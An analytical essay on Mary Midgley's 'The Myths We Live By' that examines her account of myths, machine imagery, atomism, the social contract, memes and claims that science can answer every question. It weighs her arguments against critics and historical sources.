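# Mary Midgley's The Myths We Live By (2003) on machine imagery and reductivism

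## What Midgley means by a myth, and how the book is made

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who taught at Newcastle University. She published her first book, *Beast and Man*, in 1978, in her late fifties. She wrote more than fifteen others, mostly for general readers, about ethics, animals and the place of science in human life.

Midgley's *The Myths We Live By* (2003) is a collection of 27 short chapters, about 175 pages long. She reworked articles and lectures from roughly the previous ten years to bring out their shared theme, that symbols play an important part in all thinking, even on prosaic subjects. Chapters 5 to 7, for instance, rework the 1995 essay "Reductive Megalomania", and later chapters began as papers on genetic engineering, animal experiments and the return of wolves to the wild.

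The first four chapters contain most of the general argument about myths. They come from a lecture Midgley gave in 1997 for Amnesty International, in a series titled "The Values of Science". She found the title striking because people praise science for being free of values and also look to it as a source of values, sometimes the only one. Her account of myth is largely an attempt to explain how the same people can believe both.

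### How an everyday image becomes a myth

Midgley uses "myth" to mean "imaginative patterns, networks of powerful symbols that suggest particular ways of interpreting the world", rather than the ordinary sense of a false belief or an old story. Her first example is the picture of living things as clockwork, which took hold in the seventeenth century and which she still hears in phrases like "genetic engineering". A myth in her sense need not be false, and some myths are useful.

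Midgley argues that imagery shapes thought before literal description begins, though she thinks most people treat it as decoration added to a finished idea. There are always more facts than anyone can attend to, so people have to select, and the way they imagine a subject guides what they select. Someone can therefore get every literal statement right and still go wrong because of what they never looked at. One of her cases is the antidepressant Prozac. If people picture society as a set of organisms, and organisms as sets of chemical parts, they will tend to offer an unhappy person a better drug before they ask what made that person unhappy, and they can do this while saying only true things about the drug.

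This applies to science too. Midgley grants that one part of science, its store of measurements and other plain facts, is neutral. But scientists also have to connect and interpret the facts, and for that they need general concepts and metaphors, which they can only get from everyday experience. These images later return to ordinary life, changed by their scientific use and seemingly backed by scientific authority.

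The idea of competition passed from everyday life into science and back again. Nineteenth-century writers made sense of evolution by comparing it to a market, where each trader looks out for himself and the weaker ones fail. The comparison is partly accurate, since organisms do compete for food and space. Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", applied this view of evolution to society. He started from a very abstract law that everything in the universe moves from uniformity towards variety. He reasoned that variety requires as much political freedom as possible, and that freedom means above all free trade. He concluded that charity to the poor was a mistake because it interfered with the natural elimination of the unfit. Spencer presented all this as Darwinian, which made an opinion about poor relief look like a finding of biology, and he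 found a large audience for it, especially in the United States.

Finally, people who see society as a contest notice the rivals and overlook what they share. But Midgley points out that competition cannot start without an enormous amount of cooperation. A market needs courts, roads and a currency that everyone accepts before anyone can compete in it.

The history doesn't fully support this pattern. By Midgley's own account, Spencer's preference for commercial freedom came from the economic ideas of his day, which she traces to Adam Smith's objections to eighteenth-century excise duties, and Darwin rejected Spencer's way of reasoning. Spencer took mostly a label from biology. His case is therefore good evidence that people borrow the prestige of science for their politics, but weaker evidence that an economic image shaped biology before people carried it back into politics. Darwin's reading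 of the economist Thomas Malthus on population would have been better evidence for that, but the book's index has no entry for Malthus.

### Why she wants to reshape myths and keep science

Midgley thinks people badly overestimate how fast such patterns change, and she blames two images. One comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who compared the thought of his time to a badly laid-out old city that a planner ought to knock down and replace. The other, which she traces to Nietzsche, is the newspaper death notice, in which a writer announces that God, or Art, or the Author has died, and then forgets about it. Neither image fits what happens, because a large idea is tied to unsolved problems and lasts, often in a form that is hard to recognise, until people solve them. She prefers to picture thought as an ecosystem adapting painfully to changes around it.

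Freedom is one of her examples. The writers of the Enlightenment, the European movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that set reason against inherited authority, put freedom above almost everything else. But complete commercial freedom does serious harm, and so does complete freedom to carry weapons, so people who care about freedom have to work out how it ranks against justice and compassion. Midgley calls for balancing the myth in this way, which means keeping the old ideal and adding others alongside it.

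If imagery comes before literal description, nobody can abolish it and think in bare facts. The most anyone can do is notice an image and try another next to it, as Midgley does when she offers an ecosystem in place of Descartes's city.

She also insists that she is defending science. Her targets are systems such as Marxism and behaviourism (the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour), which claimed the authority of physical science for what she regards as moral and political programmes. People blamed science when these systems disappointed them. In her view, scientists should want to be rid of such systems and be content for science to be one great department of thought among several. Her argument depends on a guess about why people distrust science. Midgley considers the more obvious explanation, that new technologies have done harm, but judges that the failed promise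 of a new wisdom "surely" matters more. She offers no evidence for that ranking, and readers exposed to industrial pollution might reverse it.

### The three Enlightenment myths

Midgley starts with myths from the Enlightenment because its ideas tend to be simple and sweeping, which made them attractive but also makes them hard to apply in detail. She picks out the myths of the social contract, omnicompetent science and inevitable progress. In the social-contract myth, people are separate individuals who owe each other only what they have agreed to. The myth of omnicompetent science is the belief that science can answer every kind of question, including questions of value. She regards this myth as the main obstacle to sorting out the others and gives it far more room than the myth of progress.

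Midgley traces belief in inevitable progress to the late eighteenth century, when confidence in human beings and their works began to replace the Christian reliance on God and an afterlife. Since H. G. Wells's time, people have imagined the future as a kind of foreign country, full of the latest technology, to which everyone is travelling whether they like it or not, though disillusion later set in.

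Progress also came to look scientific because people associated it with evolution, which Midgley thinks is a mistake. The idea that life climbs steadily upwards belongs to Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, the French naturalist who wrote about evolution before Darwin, and Darwin's theory gives it no support. As evidence that the word "evolution" itself came to imply improvement, she points out that people do not usually speak of the evolution of crime, drunkenness or careless driving, though these change over time too. They save the word for changes they view somewhat favourably, and she thinks this was one of the main reasons Darwin avoided it.

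All this counts against the claim that progress is a law of nature, but not against the more ordinary claim that some things, such as medicine or sanitation, have improved, which Midgley does not dispute. She praises the reformers who fought to put drains into British cities, and her praise makes sense only if the drains were an improvement that somebody had to bring about.

### Atomism, reductivism and dualism

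Three further terms run through the book. Atomism is the view that we should understand a whole by breaking it into its smallest parts. Midgley connects its appeal with the microscope, because people who admire what it shows come to feel that the particles at the bottom are real and the large things of daily life are mere appearance. Her counterexample is a botanist whom an explorer asks to identify a leaf. He looks at its structure and asks what tree it came from, in what soil and climate, and what has happened to it since it fell. He does not mince it up, spin it in a centrifuge and list the molecules. His method is also scientific, and it works by looking outwards from the leaf.

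Reductivism is wider than atomism. Reduction means explaining one range of things in terms of another, and Midgley accepts that it is often useful. Reductivism is the conviction that one basic kind of explanation underlies all the others and settles everything. It usually begins by declaring that many things are really one thing. Thales, one of the first Greek philosophers, said that all the elements were really water, and Nietzsche said that all motives were really forms of the will to power. Some reducers also split their basic stuff into ultimate particles, as Democritus did in ancient Greece and the physicists did in the seventeenth century. Nietzsche did not take this second step, so atomism is only one form that reductivism can take.

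Dualism, which Midgley traces to Descartes, divides a human being into two separate things, a mind and a body. Descartes thought the body was a machine and the mind was not, which left a gap between them that his successors had to address. Materialists closed it by holding that only matter is real, so that thought becomes a by-product or an illusion. Idealists kept the mind and treated physical objects as nothing more than perceptions. (Midgley counts the Scottish philosopher David Hume among the idealists, though many readers of Hume would dispute the label.) Both camps assumed that a single system had to cover everything. Dualism thus came to encourage theories that recognize only one kind of thing. This is why Midgley keeps going back to Descartes, even though her actual opponents are twentieth-century scientists who would not think he had influenced them.

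### Is the concept too loose?

So far "myth" has covered a picture of organisms as clockwork, a belief about history and a claim about the reach of science, and reviewers noticed how loosely Midgley used the word. Sharyn Clough, in a review also titled *The Myths We Live By*, called Midgley's descriptions of myth vague. Clough observed that Midgley often describes myths neutrally, as schemes for organising experience, but at other times uses "myth" and "ideology" interchangeably, and never makes clear when a neutral scheme has become as suspect as an ideology. R. A. Sharpe (2005), in *The Myths We Live By by Mary Midgley*, admired the book and urged people to read it, but found that some of its myths were pervasive metaphors while others reflected dubious values, and concluded that the term was "something of a catch-all conception". The Guardian's reviewer, in *Don't get any big ideas*, thought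 Midgley had adopted myth as a device to connect essays on very different subjects, which made it hard to keep track of what she meant by it.

The text supports Clough. In chapter 4, Midgley describes what goes wrong when Enlightenment myths get out of hand, and in the next sentence she attributes the same fault to a "pseudo-scientific ideology". In one paragraph of chapter 18, she calls the outlook of some enthusiasts for genetic engineering both an ideology and a powerful myth.

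Sharpe's complaint points to a deeper problem, which is that Midgley's advice to reshape and balance myths suits images better than false claims. The picture of an animal as a machine is neither true nor false, but it helps with some questions and gets in the way of others, so reshaping or balancing it makes sense. "Science can answer every question" is a claim, and Midgley thinks it is false. A false claim should be dropped, and in practice she treats omnicompetence that way, since she calls it absurd and wants people to get rid of it.

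Midgley never sets out a test for telling a harmful myth from a useful one, though she gives hints. Early on, she writes that bad myths distort what people select. But every myth selects, so applying this criterion would require knowing what a fair selection looked like. She also objects to people who export a way of thinking from the field where it succeeded to fields where it does not belong. But on her own account scientists have always worked with borrowed images, so borrowing itself cannot be the fault. Her more useful point is that people who export carelessly come to value the method above the aim. In the case of the leaf, the aim was to identify it, and the centrifuge would not have helped. Elsewhere she locates the trouble in exclusiveness, the belief that only one way of thinking is rational. This is a fault in how people hold an image, so it cannot provide a list of bad images,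 since the same image may be harmless or damaging depending on who holds it.

Her discussion of Spencer contains the most practical hint. She finds what she calls a black box between his grand principle and his political conclusion, full of local and personal influences that nobody had examined. One can find such a box by asking whether the principle would support a different conclusion equally well. Spencer's law of increasing variety supports free trade no more than it supports the freedom of workers to control their conditions or of citizens to protect their environment, so something other than the law must have led him to favor free trade. A reader can run this check without first agreeing that Spencer was wrong. But it only works on myths from which somebody has drawn a conclusion, and a picture can steer people's attention long before anyone does that.

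It also applies to a picture that Midgley likes. She praises Gaia, James Lovelock's concept of the whole living Earth as a single system, for expressing a proper reverence for the planet while also suggesting scientific ways to diagnose its troubles. But the reverence does not follow from the science, since someone could accept all of Lovelock's theory and decide that such a robust system can look after itself. Midgley's best reply comes from her chapter on dualism, where she says that there is nothing disreputable about bringing ideals into a view of the world, so long as people state them openly and do not present them as technical matters. She is open about her reverence. By that standard, Spencer could fairly have argued for free trade, but he was wrong to present his politics as a law of nature.

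## Machines and atoms as pictures of people, society and thought

### The world as clockwork

Spencer stated his principle openly, so people could dispute it. Midgley thinks the picture of the world as a machine is harder to dispute because many people who use it no longer notice that it is a picture. She traces it to the seventeenth century, when scientists were fascinated by clockwork automata, mechanical figures that moved by themselves. The clockwork model worked well for the solar system for a time, and scientists hoped to extend it to all knowledge. That hope seemed more and more natural as the Industrial Revolution filled Europe with machinery.

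Descartes considered the human body a machine because it is made of particles of matter, which he thought move like machine parts. Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, dropped the exception Descartes had made for the mind. In his account, an object sets off a motion in the eyes or ears that travels inwards to the heart, where it becomes a movement towards or away from the object. He held that delight and trouble of mind are only the way this motion appears to people. Midgley answers that an appearance is also a fact, and that pain and grief really do matter.

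The clockwork picture at first included God as the clock's designer, so religious people could accept it easily. God gradually dropped out, and Midgley thinks the picture then began to make less sense, because a machine needs a designer. People offer natural selection as a replacement, but she finds it "a thin idea" that doesn't satisfy the imagination. She says physicists began to give up the clockwork picture at the end of the nineteenth century, which distressed Einstein and many others. People still use its vocabulary when they look for "mechanisms" and talk of "genetic engineering".

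Midgley is wrong to list Newton with Descartes among the builders of a world in which parts move one another by direct contact, because in Newton's theory gravity acts between bodies that do not touch. Psillos and Ioannidis, in *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, treat him as a critic of the older mechanism. *Mechanisms in Science* (2022) contrasts his method with the explanations of gravity given by Descartes and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, and credits him with freeing science from their metaphysical constraints. MacIntosh (2016), in *Mechanism, in modern philosophy*, points out that simple mechanistic accounts could not explain gravity or magnetism.

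Physics began to move away from the clockwork model in 1687, when Newton published his theory of gravity, about two centuries earlier than Midgley says. This partly supports her argument, since the image evidently remained influential without backing from the best physics of the day. But it also seems to count against her claim that technology came to "dictate" people's metaphysics, since Newton lived among the same clocks as everyone else and still departed from clockwork in his physics.

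Philosophers of biology have challenged the claim that a mechanism needs a designer. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, use examples from neurobiology and molecular biology to analyse mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When a signal passes between two nerve cells, an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, calcium flows in, and the cell releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and binds to the second. This process has no cogs, and a biologist can describe every stage without supposing that anybody built it. An interest in mechanisms doesn't commit anyone to reductivism either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the philosophical movement concerned with mechanisms drew partly on work that treated levels of explanation as an alternative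 to reductivism.

The same encyclopedia entry gives Midgley some support, because it connects the movement's model of discovery with reverse engineering, in which an investigator takes a system apart to find out what each piece does. The method still comes from work on machines, even if the new mechanists no longer picture the world as clockwork. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they haven't explained what makes one division into parts, or one level of detail, better than another. Midgley's botanist faced the same choice with the leaf, and a list of molecules would have been the wrong level of detail.

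### People as components

Midgley's most striking example of people treated as things is scientific management, the system of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch and prescribed exactly how to do each task. Midgley calls this the philosophy of the conveyor belt, in which a worker is one more physical component of the production line. Managers regarded the worker's own point of view as subjective and therefore an unscientific distraction. She adds that Henry Ford and the system's inventors thought they were extending physical science into areas until then ruled by sentiment and superstition, as well as making money quickly.

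Midgley is wrong to say that economists devised the system and to associate the conveyor belt with Taylor, since it was Ford's contribution. Taylor also didn't entirely ignore what workers wanted. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he describes getting a labourer he calls Schmidt to load about 47 tons of pig iron a day instead of 12 or 13, by raising his pay from $1.15 to $1.85. But Taylor takes account only of Schmidt's wish for money. He also wrote that the man had come first in the past and that the system must come first in future, which is close to what Midgley accuses him of.

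Her other main case is behaviourist advice on child-rearing. John B. Watson, the American psychologist who founded behaviourism, told parents not to hug or kiss their children and to treat them in a detached way, like young adults. He presented this as the scientific and objective way to bring up a child, but Midgley observes that no research on the results of such an upbringing supported his advice. She suspects that it came from a fear of affection as something beneath a scientist's dignity.

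Watson's 1928 manual supports Midgley's account of the advice. She also attributes it to B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, but cites only *Walden Two*, a novel about an imaginary community, which is poor evidence of what he told real parents. She gives no reference for her remark that proper research would have pointed the other way, though she could have cited Harry Harlow's experiments of the late 1950s, in which infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a soft cloth dummy, even when a bare wire one supplied their milk.

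Behaviourists did help some children. In 1924 Mary Cover Jones, with Watson's advice, treated a small boy's fear of rabbits by bringing a rabbit gradually closer while he ate, and therapists still treat phobias by gradual exposure. So concentrating on behaviour can be useful for a particular purpose. Midgley objects to the further doctrine that motives and feelings are trivial and have no effects. Jones's success did not support that doctrine, because she was trying to remove a fear.

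### The engineer outside the machine

Midgley asks where the machine picture places the person who runs the machine. Behaviourist psychologists, she says, found it convenient and flattering to see other people as mechanisms and themselves as freely acting engineers who examine and repair them. The theory left out the subjects' own views about what was good for them, which made the work simpler and gave the psychologists more power.

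She finds the same arrangement in the more ambitious writing about biotechnology. The biologist Thomas Eisner compared a species to a loose-leaf book whose pages, the genes, might be available for transfer to other species. Midgley notes that whoever rearranges the pages is not in the book, just as the engineer who redesigns a car is not part of the car. When the human body is to be redesigned, the designer can only be something like Descartes's separate soul, which lives in its body as a yachtsman might live in a boat. So people who think they have left dualism behind bring it back when they talk of engineering human beings.

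Midgley challenges the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wrote that a living creature could now, for the first time, set out to design its own future. She asks which creature he means, and answers that it must be the biotechnologists, since human beings in general wouldn't know how to do it. She concludes that members of the public who complain about scientists "playing God" have understood the proposal correctly.

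A consistent materialist can answer the charge of dualism by saying that the engineer is a machine too. Surgeons operate on bodies without supposing that they lack bodies themselves. Skinner argued similarly in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that control runs in both directions, so that a laboratory animal also shapes the experimenter's behaviour. This reply removes the need for an immaterial mind, but it doesn't give the experimental subject any say in the experiment. Midgley's argument therefore works better as a moral complaint about people who exempt themselves from their own theories than as a proof that those theories require a soul.

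Midgley's practical objection to the engineering image is that designers understand their machines and can move simple parts between them, whereas nobody designed plants and animals. She says the loose-leaf picture, in which genes can be moved between organisms like pages between books, fails scientifically because it assumes that each gene produces one characteristic. Her objection holds for most characteristics. But by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria that carried the human gene for it, and in that case moving a single gene worked very well. Midgley allows that single projects, introduced slowly and critically, need not upset anyone's idea of nature. The insulin case also suggests that the image is sound for some purposes, and that only experiment can establish which ones.

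### The social contract

Pictures of society as a machine or a collection of atoms both treat the pieces as coming first and their connections afterwards. Midgley's main example is the social contract, which she begins by defending. The idea was a response to the doctrine that kings ruled by divine right, and to the religious wars that monarchs had started. If authority rests on the consent of the governed, a king can't simply tell his subjects that God requires them to obey. She calls the contract a wire-cutter, a tool for freeing people from mistaken allegiance to kings, churches and customs. It became a problem when people took it as a description of human beings as naturally solitary.

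Midgley argues that social atomism looked rational partly because it resembled the physics of its time, which reduced matter to hard, separate atoms like billiard balls. The two theories seemed to strengthen each other. Physicists now treat particles as essentially fields, or patterns of connection, yet social atomism still passes for scientific.

The resemblance between atoms and individuals who make contracts is easy to see, but Midgley quotes nobody who argued from one to the other. Hobbes comes close, although his image was a machine. In the preface to *De Cive*, an earlier book on politics, he compares studying the state to taking a watch apart to learn what its wheels do. He later denied that there was any empty space for atoms to move in. The fields of modern physics are no better a reason for cooperation than billiard-ball atoms were for individualism.

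Midgley's case is stronger when she turns to the people and things that a contract leaves out. Some political theorists hold that people have no duties to anyone outside their own nation-state, because foreigners are not parties to the contract. This view conflicts with another Enlightenment idea, that oppression is wrong everywhere, which inspired the campaigns against slavery. Midgley regards talk of human rights as a workable compromise between the two ideas.

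Animals and ecosystems are harder to fit into the idea of a social contract, since coral reefs and the Siberian tundra don't make contracts. Some writers have stretched the idea to include future generations, or even an agreement between humanity and nature. Midgley replies that people who want to save the whales are concerned with the whales themselves, not with keeping a promise to something remote and abstract.

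The contract also left out women at first, because each man represented his household. In *Émile*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a major theorist of the contract, demanded complete freedom in the education of boys. But he also wrote that girls should get used to restraint early and that a woman must put up even with injustice from a man. When Mary Wollstonecraft proposed in the 1790s to apply his ideals to both sexes, the writer Horace Walpole called her "a hyaena in petticoats".

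Midgley thinks that adding women as parties to the social contract is not enough. The theory's supposedly independent man relied on the care of women and the labour of men who had no vote. If everyone now tried to live as he claimed to live, nobody would be left to do that work. So she wants to rethink the idea of the individual, though she admits the way forward is far from clear.

Much of this criticism applies to the theory that all morality is a contract, not to the theory that government is one. John Locke, who defended government by consent in 1689, thought that people had a duty not to harm one another before they made any agreement. On his view, a foreigner has a claim not to be robbed or killed, whether or not he has agreed to anything. Midgley says that resting political authority on consent "is fine", so she has no reason to object to that part of Locke's theory.

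The American philosopher John Rawls revived the idea of a social contract in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) without claiming that people are solitary or selfish. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to care about the poor, so even a self-interested chooser has to consider everybody's position. Rawls assumes self-interest only within the thought experiment, to test whether an arrangement is fair. Midgley doesn't discuss Rawls in her two main chapters on the contract, and her complaint about a false picture of human nature doesn't apply to his theory.

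Midgley's complaint about exclusion applies, at least in part, to Rawls. He first described the people who choose as heads of families, and in 1989 the political theorist Susan Moller Okin criticised him for neglecting justice inside the family. But Okin also argued that his own test, applied consistently, would condemn the usual division of labour between men and women. Other philosophers have applied the test to the whole world's population. Both changes widen the contract without abandoning it. Rawls accepted, however, that he saw no natural way to include animals. He thought cruelty to them was wrong, but for reasons outside his theory of justice. Midgley could agree with him about that, since she wants people to stop treating the contract as the whole of morality.

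### Memes

The theory of memes extends atomism to thought. The British biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that spreads from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes spread from body to body. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases, ways of making pots and the idea of God. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the theory in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995).

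Midgley's first objection is that culture has no units, because it is a pattern rather than a kind of stuff. Sea water is made of molecules, but an ocean current is a way the water moves. To learn how sewage spreads through the oceans, scientists start with the wider system of currents, not with a microscope. Customs and ideas are likewise ways people act and think.

The comparison suits some parts of culture better than others. An attitude to strangers may well be like a current, but people can copy a word or a recipe piece by piece. Midgley thinks the word "meme" echoes "phoneme", linguists' term for a unit of sound, and points out that linguists never agreed on how to define phonemes. They kept using phonemes to describe languages anyway.

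Midgley asks whether memes are meant to resemble atoms or genes. If they are atoms of culture, they should be its smallest parts, but Dennett's examples include the *Odyssey*, which contains the Cyclops and many other stories that people remember separately. If they are genes, they should be hidden causes of culture, but his examples are all things anyone can see or hear, which makes them like an organism's body and behaviour, not its genes. Nobody has said what the hidden causes would be or where to find them. Dennett also concedes that brains seldom pass an idea on unaltered, whereas genes are usually copied exactly.

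Dawkins and Dennett can answer part of this objection. Dennett defines a meme as the smallest element that copies itself reliably, so its boundaries depend on what people copy. Biologists don't always agree on the boundaries of a gene either, and they used the concept for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of.

Dawkins gave his best reply about accuracy in his foreword to *The Meme Machine* (1999), by the psychologist Susan Blackmore. If a line of children each copy the previous child's drawing of a boat, the drawing soon degenerates. If each child teaches the next to fold a paper boat, the last boat may be as good as the first, because a child who sees a clumsy fold understands that it was meant to go to the middle. The children pass on the instruction, which lets them correct small errors along the way. This answer works for paper boats but helps much less with Darwinism, which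 Dawkins also counts as a meme, because people who hold that theory disagree about what its central instruction would be.

The research record supports Midgley on memetics. An academic journal devoted to the field opened in 1997 and closed in 2005. In one of its last articles, Bruce Edmonds argued that the analogy with genes had produced little of substance. Researchers including Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich have built mathematical models of cultural change that don't need distinct units or exact copying. Midgley's objection to units doesn't apply to these models, so it isn't an argument against every evolutionary account of culture.

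Midgley also thinks that belief in memes leads to fatalism. If ideas spread only because they are good at spreading, so does the theory of memes, and nobody would have a reason to accept it. Dawkins tried to avoid this result by ending his original chapter on memes with the declaration that human beings alone can rebel against their genes and memes. This again places human beings outside the machine, as its engineers. Dennett is more consistent, since he regards the mind itself as partly a product of memes. He can add that an idea may spread because people have tested it and found it true, but then his explanation includes their reasons, as Midgley wanted.

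Midgley's test case is the European witch-craze. Church authorities in the Middle Ages discouraged witch-hunting because they thought that witches were rare and false accusations likely. The great persecutions came later, between about 1500 and 1700, during the rise of modern science, and killed tens of thousands of people, mostly women. A believer in memes could say that a new meme had invaded a population with no immunity to it, and had declined once immunity developed. Midgley objects that this explains nothing. She argues that an explanation must show how people came to act against the beliefs and ideals that had earlier restrained them, which requires understanding persecution and paranoia from the inside.

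This is a convincing criticism of the bare story about immunity. But in 2019 Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry published a fuller Darwinian account of the witch-hunts, in which the beliefs that survived were those that helped the persecutions spread. Interrogators who believed that witches met in secret had a reason to torture each suspect for the names of others, and every confession produced new suspects and seemed to confirm the belief. Nobody had to design this process or profit from it. It can help explain why the hunts grew so fast once they had begun, but not why neighbours were ready to believe the accusations. Midgley holds that different questions need different kinds of explanation, so she could accept this one alongside her own.

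## The claim that science can answer every question, and the case against reduction

### Who believed in omnicompetence

If different questions need different kinds of explanation, no single kind of enquiry can answer them all. Some people have claimed that science can, and Midgley quotes them to show that she didn't invent the idea of its "omnicompetence" as satire. One was Rudolf Carnap, a German philosopher in the Vienna Circle, which tried in the 1920s and 1930s to give philosophy the standards of science. He wrote in 1928 that "there is no question whose answer is in principle unattainable by science".

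Midgley assumes that this covers questions of value, but Carnap did not think so. In the same part of his book he added that life has many dimensions outside science. In a lecture a year later at the Bauhaus, the German school of design, he said that we cannot find out what to value through theoretical knowledge, because valuing is a personal attitude and not the discovery of a fact (quoted in Damböck 2024, *Carnap's Scientific Humanism*). He compared rational thinking to a signpost, which shows people where each road leads and leaves them to choose one. He could call science unlimited because he didn't regard "What should I value?" as a question with a true answer. Midgley could still object that this excludes too much from argument, but Carnap's view is nearly the opposite of the claim that science settles moral questions.

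Midgley has better examples of people who claim that science can answer every question. The biologist Conrad Waddington wrote in 1941 that science by itself could provide mankind with a way of life. The British chemist Peter Atkins, in *Atkins vs Midgley*, an online debate with her, maintained that science is the only way to get reliable answers about reality. He thinks poems reveal something about the minds of poets and readers but add no insight, and he regards paintings as specimens for a future scientific theory of aesthetics. He expects that a computer will one day be able to assess and categorise beauty and ugliness. In *A review of On Being*, published in the Claremont Review of Books, a critic of Atkins's book asks how he knows that scientific method is the only means of discovering reality, since using scientific method to prove it would be circular. The method's record of success,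 which Atkins could cite in reply, comes mostly from the kinds of question scientists designed it for.

In *Knowledge is Not an Empire*, Midgley compared this attitude with that of the classicists who taught Greek and Roman literature throughout Europe, and who stopped believing that their subject ruled all the others only when it went out of fashion. She also raised history, which Atkins admitted he struggled with a little. He conceded that it isn't really a branch of science, though it gives scientists evidence to analyse. But he counted economics and geography as sciences, and asked what was wrong with wanting evidence that other people can test.

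Nothing is wrong with wanting evidence, but historians want it too. If "science" covers every enquiry that relies on evidence, hardly anyone would deny that science is the way to get reliable answers, and the claim that it can answer every question gives physics no special authority. If "science" means physics, chemistry and biology, the claim is bold, and history is an exception to it. Atkins falls back on saying that only science gives a *fundamental* understanding of reality, including consciousness.

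### Nehru and the two meanings of "science"

Midgley cites Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, to show how far this faith spread beyond philosophers and scientists. In a speech she dates to 1960, he said that science alone could solve the problems of hunger, poverty, illiteracy, superstition and "deadening custom and tradition", and that the future belonged to those who make friends with science.

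Midgley asks what Nehru can have meant by "science", since a body of findings could not do all this. Chemists can show how to make fertiliser, but a government also needs good laws, honest politicians and some understanding of the traditions it means to sweep away. She thinks Nehru knew this and silently counted these things as part of science. He expected the humane, liberal outlook of the Enlightenment to come with its chemical discoveries. But the discoveries don't guarantee that outlook, and other people have used them to cause industrial pollution and refine methods of torture.

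Nehru used these words earlier than Midgley says, in a message to the Indian Science Congress in January 1938, under British rule. The message opens the collection *Jawaharlal Nehru on Science*. The date matters because his views developed. In 1957 he warned the Congress that if science cut itself off from morality, people might use its power for evil purposes. By 1962 he was saying that science without some ethical approach might lead to disaster. So Midgley is wrong to suggest that Nehru had not thought about the harm science could do by 1960. But his later speeches support her distinction, since he came to think that scientists had to bring ethics to their work from outside it.

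### What reducers want

Atkins's word "fundamental" belongs to a picture in which each science rests on another, with physics at the bottom. Midgley accepts that treating many things as one stuff, or breaking that stuff into particles, can be a good start to a longer analysis. Once her botanist has identified the leaf, he might well want to know its chemistry.

She also argues, more strongly, that nobody reduces things merely for simplicity. People who wanted only a unified theory could explain matter as a form of mind as easily as mind as a form of matter, so they must have another motive for choosing one over the other. In the cases she describes, that motive was usually anger at the churches. Hobbes wanted to discredit the wars of religion, and Nietzsche wanted to deflate the sentimentality of his Lutheran upbringing. She compares reducers to puritans who expect a reward for their self-denial.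 Her most extravagant example is the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 called the limbs of a civilised worker "mere parasites" and looked forward to a time when people would turn the stars into efficient heat-engines.

Materialists have a reason for their choice other than hostility to the church. Drugs, injuries and diseases change the way people think, while thinking seems to change nothing outside the body unless somebody moves. Some reductions also don't demean what they explain. Midgley admits that explaining chemistry by physics is a mild case, but says that it still ranks physics as more real. Yet nobody thought less of light when James Clerk Maxwell concluded in the 1860s that it was an electromagnetic wave. Even where Midgley is right about a motive, the motive doesn't show that the theory is false. Hobbes could have hated religious war and also been right about matter.

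Her advice about economy is more useful. She says a rational person looks for the most economical account that gives the explanation needed, and so must work out what needs explaining before throwing anything away. She gets support from the molecular biologist Francis Crick, himself a keen reducer, who complained that physicists bring theories to biology that are too neat to fit the data. Evolution can only build on what is already there, so a process that looks hopelessly complicated to a physicist may have been the simplest one available.

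### One world, many maps

Midgley compares knowledge to an atlas rather than a building with physics as its foundation. The first pages of an atlas show the same world in several maps, with frontiers on one and climates on another. Nobody thinks these maps contradict each other, because readers use them to answer different questions. She calls this view pluralism, the recognition that there are many independent forms of knowledge.

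Midgley tells the map story most fully in *Pluralism*, a magazine article of 2002. She imagines someone who thinks all real facts are physical and therefore tries to replace the political map with a more detailed physical one. He can mark every fence and fort along a frontier, but a traveller will still not know what language or laws to expect on the other side. She says physics is a terminus like the North Pole. People making a physical enquiry should end up there, but it is no help to anyone trying to go somewhere else.

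Her other image is a huge aquarium that nobody can see from above. People look in through small windows, in poor light, and must work out together whether the fish at one window is the one they just saw at another. The aquarium adds to the atlas image the idea that observers can make mistakes and correct each other. Both images assume one real world, and Midgley firmly rejects the idea that people construct it. Everyone who looks at the Himalayas sees them differently, but the mountains exist whatever anyone thinks.

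In *Life is too big for atomic minds* (Times Higher Education, 2001), the physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis reviewed an earlier book in which Midgley had used the atlas analogy, and called her case against this kind of reductionism "decisive". Tallis was a friendly reader, whom Midgley thanks in the acknowledgements to *The Myths We Live By*. But the analogy rules out less than he suggests. A materialist can agree that a frontier is not a line of fences and still hold that no frontier moves unless something physical changes, such as what people write on documents or where soldiers stand. The atlas analogy is compatible with this kind of dependence, which philosophers call supervenience.

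Midgley's own example of two conflicting maps also supports both sides of the argument over reduction. Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, calculated that the earth could not have stayed warm for as long as Darwin's theory required. Kelvin was wrong, so biologists would have been mistaken to defer to the supposedly more fundamental science. But physicists did much to remove the conflict by discovering radioactivity and later the nuclear reactions that heat the sun.

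### George comes home

In a 1992 *New Scientist* article, Atkins conceded that people would always need history and law, because the deeper scientific account was too cumbersome for daily use. Midgley replies by asking anyone who believes this to translate the sentence "George was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday" into the language of physics.

The translator would need physical terms for "allowed", "home", "prison" and "Sunday", and even for "George", since physics does not deal with individuals. Most of the physical details are irrelevant, because the sentence is true whether George took a bus or walked. It matters that he had been serving a prison term and that somebody with authority let him go, and this depends on courts, laws and decisions that may be far away from the prison gate. So Midgley thinks the physical version would not only be cumbersome but would fail to convey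 the sentence's meaning at all.

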